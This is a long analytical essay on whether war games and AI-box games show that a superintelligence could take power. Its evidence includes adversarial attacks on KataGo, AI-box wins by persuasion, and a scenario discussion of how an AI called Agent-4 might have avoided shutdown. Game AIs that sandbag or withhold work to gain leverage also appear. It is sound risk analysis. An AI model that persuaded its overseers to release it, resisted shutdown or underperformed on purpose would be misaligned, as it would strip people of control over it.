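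An official could also refuse to talk to the AI, which would make its persuasive skill useless. Governments probably could not keep this up if Kwa is right that everyone of strategic importance will need AI advisers. Kamien and colleagues analysed the position such an adviser would hold. Their "maven" has information that matters to the players of a game but does not play in it, and can make certain outcomes the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. An AI that advised several governments might steer them in this way without asking for access to anything, as long as they believed what it told them.

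Officials also usually know more about the issue than the participants did, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among better-informed participants, at 5.4 points against 7.0. Officials have more at stake than a pound or an opinion, and they can sleep on a decision and ask colleagues, which participants couldn't do in a 14-minute chat.

How much consultation would help depends on the rules for making the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 48% chance of winning over each of five officials and a human has a 30% chance, and that the officials decide independently. If any one of them can grant access, the AI succeeds 96% of the time and the human 83%. If a majority must agree, the figures are 46% and 16%. If all five must agree, they are 2.5% and 0.2%. Real officials would influence one another, so one persuaded official might win over the others, or one sceptic might dissuade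 them. In a tabletop exercise, one person often plays the whole government, so an AI player needs to win over only that person.

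## Whether the AI would match the player at everything the plan needs

An AI with all the trust and access it needed could still fail because it was bad at one of the steps. The competence premise is that the real AI would be at least as good as the AI player at everything the plan requires, which rules out this kind of failure.

The obvious case for the premise is that a superintelligence is by definition far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so we would expect it to do at least as well as a volunteer at a tabletop exercise. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, compares a superintelligence to the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. His opponents can predict that he will win even though they can't predict his exact moves, since anyone who could reliably do that would be as good as he is.

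This reasoning applies only to games where a stronger player can find moves that a weaker one doesn't expect. Carlsen has no advantage at noughts and crosses, because a careful child can always force a draw. AISafety.info accepts this condition but argues that the real world easily meets it, since an AI could make money, persuade people, hack computers, develop weapons or combine all of these in ways nobody has thought of. If the AI found nothing better, it could still copy the human's plan.

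People can safely bet on Magnus Carlsen at chess because they have seen him play. Stockfish's developers can say that it outplays any human, even on old or low-end hardware, because it has played a huge number of games. No AI has a similar record of taking power from governments, so confidence in the AI has to come from the definition of superintelligence or from how well the AI does at other things.

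### What "superhuman" means

If a superintelligence is defined as better than any human at everything a takeover plan could require, the competence premise is true by definition, but the argument covers only systems that meet that definition. To apply it to a particular AI, such as the next model from a leading company, someone would first have to show that this AI is good at every step of the plan, which is what the premise was supposed to establish. AISafety.info's broad use of "intelligence", for any traits that go into making effective decisions, has the same drawback, because no set of test scores could show that an AI has all of those traits.

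The usual definition also contains the word "nearly". Suppose an AI is better than the best humans at 95 of 100 relevant skills. A plan that uses ten of the 100, picked at random, has about a 42% chance of including at least one of the other five.

"Superhuman" could instead mean better on average, which is closer to what tests measure. In the four-step plan described earlier, a human with an 80% chance at each step succeeds 41% of the time. An AI that never fails three of the steps but has a 30% chance at the fourth averages 82.5% per step, which is higher than the human's average, but it completes the plan only 30% of the time. Strong performance on some steps can make up for a weak one in the average, but not in a plan that needs every step to work.

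### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

A well-known result in the board game Go shows this can happen to a real system. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human professional.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary practised against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't see the numbers inside the network. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

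The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture.

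The second adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Humans can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

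Yet the adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. An amateur playing the adversary would therefore do better than KataGo, even though KataGo would easily beat the amateur. Every move the amateur would have made was open to KataGo, but KataGo misjudged the position and chose something else. The copying proof shows only that a good enough plan is available to the stronger agent, so the competence premise has to exclude failures like this one.

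A weakness like this can easily have almost no effect on a rating. Suppose dangerous rings come up in one ordinary game in 10,000. Even if KataGo lost every such game, its overall win rate would fall by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point. But an opponent who knows how to produce the rings can do so in almost every game. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot has no reason to try to exploit it.

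### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This worked well against the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own, after more than twice as much of this training. The second put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and the program learned to stop them. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design was causing the weakness.

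| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Win rate of a ring adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
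| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries received different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, another adversary won 81% of games against the program that had been through the nine rounds when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. But the defended programs kept losing to new variations on the ring, though humans find these variations about equally easy to handle.

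Later work has reduced the problem but not solved it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining transformer blocks with more traditional ones resisted the ring adversary better than a network with only the traditional blocks. This is encouraging, but resisting new adversaries is harder than resisting a known one. Tseng and colleagues had suggested training programs against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this kind in a two-player setting other than Go. These methods generally made programs harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against each program.

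According to its training log, KataGo began moving its self-play to stronger transformer networks in August 2026. The win rates in the table therefore don't apply to its current networks. But a transformer lost to the ring attack in 2024, so the change of design alone is not a strong reason to think the weakness is gone.

A human also beat KataGo by more conventional play in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months, and he won the deciding game by playing for territory and avoiding aggressive fights. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he said before the match that beating AI in an even game was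 currently impossible, so KataGo's superiority on average is not in doubt.

Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it doesn't take desperate risks when behind. If he is right, this matters for a rogue AI, which would probably start with far fewer resources than its opponents and might need a gamble that a human playing the AI's side would readily take. However, this is one player's impression of three games, and KataGo won the first of them after Shin's estimated chance of winning had passed 99%. Developers can also train an AI to play from behind, as they did with chess programs that specialise in playing with missing pieces.

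### Why general systems may be different

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo's network stays the same from one game to the next, so it can lose the same way a hundred times. A person who had lost ten rings would start avoiding them. A general AI with a memory might do the same, and its developers could tell it about the problem, as one can tell a novice Go player, whereas KataGo would have to be retrained.

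The attackers could also practise against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. A company might still have a copy of its own AI after the original went rogue, but practising against it would be slower and less reliable. A Go game has a clear winner within minutes, while nobody can run a thousand trial negotiations between an AI and a real government.

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to build a program without such weaknesses, because each turn allows only a limited set of moves, every opponent in training is trying to win, and the program is already far better than humans. If developers can't do it in Go, they will probably find it harder in the open-ended world. This is a good reason not to assume that greater ability will remove blind spots, but it gives little idea of how likely a superintelligence is to have one in a skill that a takeover plan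 needs, or whether humans would find it in time.

### Research agents in 2026

General AI systems in 2026 were also uneven, even when no one was trying to make them fail. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a top conference.

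The agents did all the engineering, with human help on only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

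The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. A takeover plan would need someone to notice that an approach had failed and start again, which a human playing the AI does almost without thinking. The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed a similar weakness when they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had probably never set up.

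Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, which came out later, and stronger models may well do better. None of these systems is a superintelligence. The experiment shows that the same general system can be excellent at engineering and have poor judgment, so an AI's success at technical tasks isn't enough to establish the competence premise.

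The weak skill is also hard to predict. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 of their collaborators, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, roughly the opposite of what happened. An umpire judging what a future AI would find difficult is unlikely to do better.

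### Enough skill for one plan

The premise requires only that the AI do at least as well as the human player over the whole plan. Being bad at something the plan doesn't involve, such as Go, doesn't make a rogue AI less dangerous. The AI can also be worse than the player at some steps if it makes up for them at others. In the four-step example, an AI that always succeeds at three of the steps needs only a 41% chance of success at the fourth to match the human.

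The AI might also get around a weak skill. AISafety.info mentions that it could employ people, so an AI that was bad at negotiating could hire a negotiator. It could also choose a plan that didn't involve negotiating. Either way, it would have to know that it was bad at negotiating, and it might not. KataGo was more than 99% confident of winning in positions it was about to lose. Knowing isn't always enough either, since the research agents received accurate criticism and carried on much as before.

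The AI player's win with one plan sets no minimum for how well a real AI would do with another, but wins with several plans would be stronger evidence that a real AI could succeed with at least one. Suppose three AI players win, one by hacking, one by bribery and one by building up a legitimate business, and that for each plan, a real AI has a 30% chance of lacking a skill the plan needs. If those chances are independent, there is about a 97% chance that the AI can carry out at least one of the three plans. They are not independent if every plan uses the missing skill. Nearly all plans for taking power depend on noticing problems in time to change course, though hardly any depend on a skill as specific as handling a ring of Go stones.

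## The AI-box games tested against the premises

The AI-box games, in which a gatekeeper talks by text to a person playing a confined AI and may release it, are the best case for the lower-bound argument. The decisive move is persuading the gatekeeper, and the AI player has to do this rather than announce it, so no umpire has to guess whether it would work.

### The 2002 games and their rules

Yudkowsky played the AI in both 2002 games and won, against Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. He would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 for keeping the AI confined. The players had agreed beforehand only to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours.

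After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol as a guide for later ones. These are the rules that matter most for the argument:

| Rule | Side it helps |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up | AI player |
| The gatekeeper alone decides, and has the authority to release the AI | AI player |
| The gatekeeper may not consult friends or make the AI face a committee | AI player |
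| The AI player states the result of every simulated test, and a claimed cancer cure counts as real | AI player |
| The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game | Gatekeeper |
| A release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and willingly | Gatekeeper |
| The gatekeeper may refuse without a reason, or drop out of character | Gatekeeper |
| The gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules | Gatekeeper |

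Yudkowsky says he followed the AI player's restrictions in both 2002 games but only later thought of the gatekeeper's. Objections to the rules that help the AI player are therefore stronger against later games than against the first two. The protocol is meant to settle a disagreement rather than provide a fair contest, so it is acceptable for one side to have no chance of winning.

### Wins and losses

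Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into letting the AI out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he won the first and lost the next two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Overall, he won three of five games. If those games were a fair sample, the one-sided 95% lower limit on his win rate would be about 19%.

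The games were not a fair sample, because Yudkowsky chose his opponents and decided after each game whether to continue. The conditions also changed. The first two gatekeepers said they could not imagine what even a superhuman AI could say to persuade them, while the later ones seemed to him merely curious. In the later games, the gatekeeper stood to lose a large sum by releasing the AI, though Yudkowsky had checked that they could afford it. His two wins in the first two games give a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit of about 22% on his win rate, but his one win in the three later games gives a limit below 2%. The protocol describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

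Tuxedage, a member of the online forum LessWrong, has the other long record. He lost his first game as the AI, then beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic in 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that game; the other win in the title was as a gatekeeper. He then lost two games that the gatekeepers paid $300 to play, with stakes of $750 if he won. After two more wins, he put his record as the AI at three wins and three losses, which would give a lower limit of about 15%.

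A few other people have won as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes how Datawitch gave in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes another win. But in 2013 Tuxedage knew of only two winners among many games, himself and Yudkowsky, until a reader pointed out a third.

Losses by the AI player are harder to count. One player, Fjoelsvider, gave up after 80 minutes against Tuxedage as gatekeeper. Two readers of Datawitch's account mentioned that they had won as gatekeepers. One said they had won "with ease", and the other wondered whether most gatekeepers who win ever report it. Unreported losses could make winning as the AI look much easier than it is. If 40 people each play the AI role once with a 5% chance of winning, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them wins.

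Luck of this kind is a poor explanation for the two long records. A player with a 5% chance per game would win at least three of five games only about 0.1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage were probably either much better players than that or facing gatekeepers who were unusually easy to persuade.

### Facts the AI player decides

The adjudication premise, that moves work about as often in the world as in the game, still matters here. The persuasion may depend on facts about the imaginary AI, and the protocol lets the AI player decide those facts. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say the AI has provided one, and both players must treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper examines the AI's source code, the AI player says what the examination shows. Yudkowsky justifies this by assuming that the AI is advanced enough to rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts.

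A real gatekeeper could have a laboratory test the cure, and a real AI might not have one. So a release that depended on the cure would result partly from the AI player announcing that it had one. The rule requires the gatekeeper to accept that the cure exists, but the gatekeeper doesn't have to care and may still refuse to release the AI.

In one of his two expensive losses, Tuxedage played with this rule reversed. The gatekeeper, Alexei, worried that the AI player could win too easily by inventing a convenient backstory, so they agreed that Alexei would decide the facts instead. Alexei kept the AI confined and was convinced afterwards that he would have lost under the usual rule. Tuxedage had expected the change to make little difference. He also blamed his own misjudgment of Alexei's personality and Alexei's having to leave as soon as the time was up. One game can't separate these causes,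 but Alexei's opinion is a reason to ask how much any win under the usual rule depended on facts that the AI player made up.

The definition of a win errs in the opposite direction, by being too strict. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count, and neither does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a machine design or a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Some games that the AI player officially lost may therefore include moves that would have freed a real AI. The strict definition also makes the wins harder to dismiss.

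### What a confined AI would have to work with

The options premise, that the real AI could make every move the AI player made, looks easy to satisfy because the player only types. A real AI might also have real money or a working cure to offer, and it could keep talking for months, whereas Tuxedage's longest reported game lasted about six hours.

However, the player also relies on having a single gatekeeper who can't leave or ask for help, which a developer doesn't have to provide. A reader of Tuxedage's post suggested using several gatekeepers, some of them unknown to the AI, with scheduled breaks, a delay before any release, and other people checking the transcripts for lies. In 2002, Yudkowsky had listed versions with a committee as possible future tests, but said he didn't have time to run them. A second reader replied that a better mind than Tuxedage's could probably keep up the pressure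 despite the breaks. That may be right, but no human win under those conditions supports it, so the expectation that the AI would succeed rests on its assumed ability.

A required week of real time between agreeing to release the AI and releasing it might have changed at least one result, Tuxedage's win as the AI against SoundLogic. Under the protocol, a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think doesn't get one, because the AI player can declare that the week has passed. When readers asked SoundLogic after the game whether he stood by the release, he was unsure at first and wanted to see how he felt in a week or so. After more thought, he said that he did not stand by it.

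AI companies no longer confine their systems the way they are confined in the games. Datawitch points out that OpenAI and Google connected their AIs to the internet within months of launching them. One reader replied that AI companies still have a different kind of gatekeeper, the employees who read a model's output and help decide whether it is safe to release. The reader thought many of them overestimate how hard they are to persuade. The games are some evidence for that worry, but these employees can run real tests and talk to colleagues, and no single employee has to decide by the end of a conversation.

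The games also test the knowledge premise, that the real AI would know or could find out everything the player relied on. Tuxedage prepared for SoundLogic by researching his opinions and personality, partly through other people, and said that a high percentage of the arguments he used were tailored to SoundLogic. Ra was Datawitch's housemate and so had an even better source of such information.

Datawitch thinks that an AI able to read years of someone's private messages would know that person equally well. This is plausible if the AI has those messages, but a confined AI would have only what its developers gave it and what the gatekeeper typed, and the developers could withhold the gatekeeper's name. One of Tuxedage's readers argued that a person's typing reveals too little for even a perfect AI to exploit easily. Another expected individual differences to hardly matter, because a superintelligence's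 best methods would work on almost anyone. The games can't settle this disagreement, since the winner who described his preparation had studied his opponent.

Knowing the opponent can also backfire. Tuxedage had interacted with Alexei before and assumed this gave him an advantage, which made him overconfident when he agreed to let Alexei decide the facts. He misjudged how Alexei would react, and Alexei knew his methods too. The other gatekeeper who beat him at those stakes, who stayed anonymous, prepared by reading his accounts of earlier games and thought there was a large chance of losing without them. People guarding the first superintelligence would have no such accounts of it, only records of earlier AIs that might behave differently.

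The competence premise is stronger for the AI-box games than for most takeover plans, because the games require only one skill, persuasion, and current AI systems already out-persuade elite debaters in text.

### Releasing someone who is not an AI

A gatekeeper who releases the AI player knows that nothing dangerous will get out. This is the most serious objection to applying the result to the real world because it concerns the response premise, which is that people would react to a real AI as they reacted to the player. One reader asked how Datawitch's decision could show what Datawitch would do when facing a superintelligence that might be hostile.

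Some reasons for releasing the AI exist only in the game. A gatekeeper who worries about AI might think that a publicised release would make other people take the danger seriously. A curious gatekeeper might want to reward an impressive performance. The protocol bans the AI player from offering real-world inducements, but it can't remove motives that the gatekeeper already has.

Gatekeepers with these motives could still have been trying to win. SoundLogic had won all his earlier games as gatekeeper, and he paid Tuxedage $20 to play and another $40 for losing. Datawitch reports playing to win, but played without money because $20 was too little to matter to a well-paid software engineer. But even the thousands of dollars at stake in Yudkowsky's later games are a small loss compared with releasing something that could kill everyone.

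Datawitch replies that although the stakes are lower in the game, the gatekeeper's task is also much easier. The gatekeeper has to hold out for two hours rather than full-time, and the opponent isn't superintelligent. Datawitch doesn't claim that these differences balance exactly, but calls the wins "at least weak evidence" that a superintelligence could escape.

The weaker opponent belongs to the player step, and the lower stakes belong to the setting step. Suppose a human player gets released in 20% of games, but only one in four of the gatekeepers who released the player would have done so if the danger were real. The human's chance of release in the real world is then 5%. A superintelligence should do better than 5%, but the game doesn't measure how much better, so it doesn't show that the AI would reach 20%. If none of the gatekeepers would have released a real AI, the human's real-world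 chance is zero, and the game gives no lower bound above zero for the superintelligence.

Another of Datawitch's readers compared the game to prison, where inmates talk to guards every day and hardly ever escape. A hospital worker replied that escapes are less rare than that and gave several examples, but none in which a guard agreed to let a prisoner go. Prison guards have a job to lose and know that the danger is real. If persuasion works on them as rarely as the first reader suggested, that is a reason to expect humans to succeed much less often in the real world than in these games. Neither reader offered statistics, and most prisoners presumably don't prepare as Tuxedage did.

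Larger bets would help to test the objection about stakes. One reader of Datawitch's post offered to play the gatekeeper and risk between $10,000 and $100,000, at odds of ten to one in the AI player's favour. An AI player with more than about a 9% chance of winning would profit on average by accepting. The offer is therefore a reasonable challenge to anyone who claims to win often, though a player with a 10% chance would still lose at least $1,000 nine times out of ten, which not everyone can afford.

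### Who volunteers to be a gatekeeper

Yudkowsky decided to play only against people who really advocated confining AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. This suited his aim of refuting them, but such people may prepare less than a cautious guard would. Tuxedage accepted the highest bidders, so his gatekeepers were people willing to pay to find out how he might beat them. Both recruited from a small online community with an unusual interest in AI. One of Tuxedage's readers suspected that its members are too ready to take a clever argument seriously, and that the general population would make safer gatekeepers.

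A developer could select stubborn gatekeepers, perhaps by using the game as a test. Suppose half of the candidates would release the AI 40% of the time and the other half never would, for an average of 20%. If each candidate plays three games and the developer keeps only those who don't release the AI in any of them, the average falls to about 7%. A superintelligence might persuade people whom no human could, but the human record against volunteers would be weak evidence of its chances against this group.

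The players' own predictions are not much help. Before their games, SoundLogic and the two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage all put their chance of losing at 2% or less, although SoundLogic raised his to 10% after hearing about earlier games. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance of winning against Alexei, before they changed the rules, and an 85% chance against the anonymous gatekeeper. If those figures had been right, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both games.

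SoundLogic's estimate of the chance that a question-answering superintelligence could persuade him rose from 30% before the game to at least 99% afterwards. The change shows how strongly losing affected him, but it doesn't measure what a superintelligence could do.

### The secret transcripts

Under the protocol, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky defends this rule by arguing that people who read a transcript would decide the winning argument would not have worked on them, and conclude that they were safe.

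He was right about how some readers would react. When pinkgothic published an account, the first commenter recalled this reasoning, then said he would never have done what the gatekeeper did if he had been worried about the AI. The commenter may have been overconfident, or he may have noticed that the gatekeeper was treating the AI as a game character. Because the account is public, other people can at least argue about which it was.

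Without a game's log, readers can't tell whether the gatekeeper was persuaded by something a real AI could also say, and they can't rule out cheating. A reader of Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted third party read the log and report only a few facts, such as whether the AI player offered a bribe and whether the gatekeeper gave in in order to spread the word about AI safety. Tuxedage had already done part of this by having the gatekeeper from an earlier game check the log of his win over SoundLogic. The checker, whom Tuxedage called only a "sorta independent" authority, confirmed that both players had followed the rules. This makes cheating less likely but doesn't show whether a real AI could have persuaded SoundLogic the same way.

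Publishing everything would also affect the games. Datawitch said things to Ra that they would not have wanted posted online, and believes the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. An AI player might hold back, and a gatekeeper would have a reputation to protect.

Hal Finney's suggestion avoids most of these problems. He recommended that other people publicly question the gatekeeper before the game and offer reasons to keep the AI confined. Readers would then know how firmly the gatekeeper had opposed releasing the AI, even if the game stayed secret.

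A large, properly designed trial seems unlikely. Yudkowsky said losing ruined two days for him, and Tuxedage spent nearly as long making sure SoundLogic was all right afterwards as he had on the game. A university ethics committee would probably object to hundreds of sessions like that.

### The minimum the games set

The gatekeepers in the 2002 games reasoned that nothing would persuade them because they could think of nothing that would, and the games refuted this. Alexei drew the same lesson from a game he won. He called relying on his inability to imagine a persuasive argument "a terrible method" for estimating how likely he was to be persuaded.

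If the reports are honest, the games show that some people, under these rules, can be talked into a simulated release. A superintelligence playing the same game against the same gatekeepers, and knowing what the human player knew, should be able to do at least as well. The lower bound applies only to games played under these conditions. Extending it to a real release would require showing that the gatekeepers would have made the same choice if they had believed the danger was real, and the games provide no evidence of that.

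## What it shows when the human playing the AI loses

Tuxedage lost his first AI-box game as the AI and won his next, so the loss did not show the limit of his own ability, let alone a superintelligence's. People call human play only a lower bound because a superintelligence may succeed far more often than a human player. If the human playing the AI never wins, the lower bound is about zero, and a superintelligence's chance of taking power could be anywhere between zero and certainty.

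A loss by the human playing the AI would set an upper bound on what a real AI could do only if the human played at least as well as that AI, and nobody thinks that. Chess shows how misleading a weaker player's loss can be. Stockfish usually lost to titotal, an amateur, when it started without its queen. A program trained for such games later played without its queen against masters and grandmasters who were missing only a knight, and it outscored all but one of them.

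### The player's handicaps

The person playing the AI has very little time to plan. In Adler's game, each half-hour round covered a few months. If a round covers three months, the player has one minute to plan each three days of the AI's actions. A real AI would have the full three months and could have many copies work on the plan. A thousand copies running around the clock would work for more than two million hours in total.

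The time limit handicaps both sides, because the people playing governments have the same limit and each of them stands in for thousands of officials. It probably handicaps the AI more, because thinking fast and running many copies of itself are a large part of the advantage a superintelligence would have over a government.

The player also lacks most of the skills the plan needs. An AI researcher who wants to move money through shell companies may not know how. A generous umpire makes up for this by allowing the move anyway. A strict umpire, who asks how the money would get past the bank's checks, may refuse a move that a superintelligence could have explained and carried out. Strict rulings therefore make an AI player's wins more convincing and losses less so.

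Some losses come from the timing of the AI's abilities in the game. One participant in an exercise found that the outcome depended heavily on when abilities such as superhuman persuasion became available. A player whose character becomes persuasive only in the last round may lose for that reason alone.

Players may also overlook a winning strategy. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and shuts it down. The AI Futures Project later listed this shutdown as a difference from its newer scenario. In an online discussion, a reader asked why Agent-4 had not protected itself in time and listed several things it could have done. A co-author of *AI 2027* called this the best objection the team had received so far. He found the strategies plausible, though perhaps riskier than the reader supposed, and said none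 had come up in the team's exercises, which he thought might be due to the players' lack of imagination.

The strategies were all for Agent-4, so the players he meant must be those who played the AI. His remark is therefore a good reason to doubt that we can infer much about a better planner from their losses. It is not evidence that the strategies would have worked, since no opponent had tried to stop them. The author had also suggested another explanation, that Agent-4 might be very good at AI research but not good enough at company politics to get its way. If that is right, the AI players may have missed less than the reader thought. People playing the human side can also lack imagination, in which case some of the AI's wins came too easily.

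Suppose a winning strategy exists and each person playing the AI has a 10% chance of thinking of it. Ten players who think independently would all miss it 35% of the time. Players who have read the same scenarios and the same forums will tend to miss the same things, so the real figure would be higher.

A loss can still show a limit that applies to a superintelligence too, if the obstacle that stopped the player would have stopped anyone. Suppose the AI player fails to copy the AI out of a data centre because the hardware lets too little data leave the building. A superintelligence would face the same hardware, so it could not succeed by that route either, although it might find another. If the player failed because the round ended before the plan was ready, the loss is almost no evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Organisers should therefore record why the AI player lost.

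### Games in which the AI held back

In some games the AI doesn't take over because its player never tries. The clearest reported case is the exercise in which misaligned AIs declined to build superintelligent successors because they doubted they could control them, the same problem their developers had.

People who discussed the game online disagreed about whether real AIs would do the same. One argued that the pressures on human companies would also affect AIs. An AI might reason that if it refused, a rival company's AI would go ahead anyway, and developers would tend to favour AIs that believed their own methods of control were good enough. Another replied that people race partly because they are unsure the danger is real, and that more capable AIs would be less uncertain. A third said that the AIs' caution would last only while the problem was too hard for them, and that a machine slightly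 smarter than humans might solve it.

The discussion doesn't settle what a real AI would do, but it concerns only the AI's reasons for acting, not whether it could win. The game is weak evidence that misaligned AIs might have a reason to wait, but not that they would have failed if they had tried to take power.

In another game, the American AI refused to do any more research on AI capabilities until people it trusted ran the companies, but was still willing to sabotage China's progress. According to a participant, it was following its specification and did not trust the company's leadership to do the same. The participant thought the game was unrealistic because it began with an optimistic mix of AI values. Refusing to work was a way for this AI to gain influence, so it would be wrong to count the game as one in which the AI stood aside.

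The other players can easily misread the AI's behavior. In another exercise, an AI on humanity's side kept declaring that it was deliberately underperforming. The Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the person playing it explained that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

A win rate is misleading if its losses include games in which the human playing the AI never tried to take over. Suppose the player takes over in three games out of ten, tries and fails in three, and never tries in four. The win rate is 30% of all games but 50% of attempts. The 50% figure is more relevant to the lower-bound argument, which is about what an AI could do.

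However, this win rate may be too high. If the AI player held back in two of the four remaining games because an attempt looked hopeless, those games are also evidence that takeover is difficult, and excluding them leaves only games in which the AI was in a good position. Counting them as failures gives three wins in eight, or about 38%. The organisers could ask the AI player afterwards whether the AI could have won if it had wanted to. The answer would be an opinion, but it would at least help distinguish an AI that lacked a motive from one that lacked an opportunity. The humans' easy win in Kwa's first game fits neither case, because the pause prevented a superintelligence from being developed.

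### A loss has to count for something

A loss can still teach something. But if someone takes every win by the AI player as confirmation of the danger, and explains away every loss by saying that a superintelligence would have done better, they will be just as worried after any game, and the exercise can't teach them how hard takeover is.

Let "easy" be the hypothesis that a superintelligence could take power without much difficulty, and "hard" the hypothesis that it could not. Bayes' rule gives the probability of "easy" after a loss:

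P(easy | loss) = P(easy) × P(loss | easy) / [P(easy) × P(loss | easy) + P(hard) × P(loss | hard)]

Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.5 to takeover being easy and 0.5 to it being hard, and thinks the AI player would win 80% of games if it is easy and 60% if it is hard. A win raises the probability that takeover is easy to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 0.57, and a loss lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 0.33.

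The direction of the update doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a win is more likely when takeover is easy, a loss must be less likely, because the chances of winning and losing add up to 1. So a loss lowers the probability of "easy", if only slightly. It could leave that probability unchanged only if the AI player lost equally often under both hypotheses, and then a win would leave it unchanged too.

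How much each result teaches depends on the game:

| | Chance of a win if takeover is easy | Chance of a win if it is hard | P(easy) after a win | P(easy) after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Umpire who favours the AI either way | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Weak AI player and strict umpire | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

If the umpire nearly always favours the AI, whether or not takeover is really easy, a win for the AI player is almost no evidence that takeover is easy, and a loss is only slightly stronger evidence that it is hard. No amount of skill from the AI player would fix this, because the umpire's rulings hardly depend on the facts.

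The claim that only wins count is closest to true for the weak player with the strict umpire, where a win is strong evidence and a loss barely changes the estimate. But such a player hardly ever wins. In a game that the AI player usually wins, a loss must change the estimate more than a win does, because the reader expected a win. In the first example, a win moves the probability by 7 percentage points and a loss moves it by 17. It is therefore inconsistent to say both that AI players nearly always win and that their occasional losses can be ignored.

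Losses add up as evidence even when each one is nearly worthless alone. If the weak player lost 100 independent games, the probability of "easy" would fall from 0.5 to about 0.04. Real games wouldn't be independent, because they would share umpires and many players, and a strategy that everyone overlooks would be missing from all 100. The probability should still fall, but by much less.

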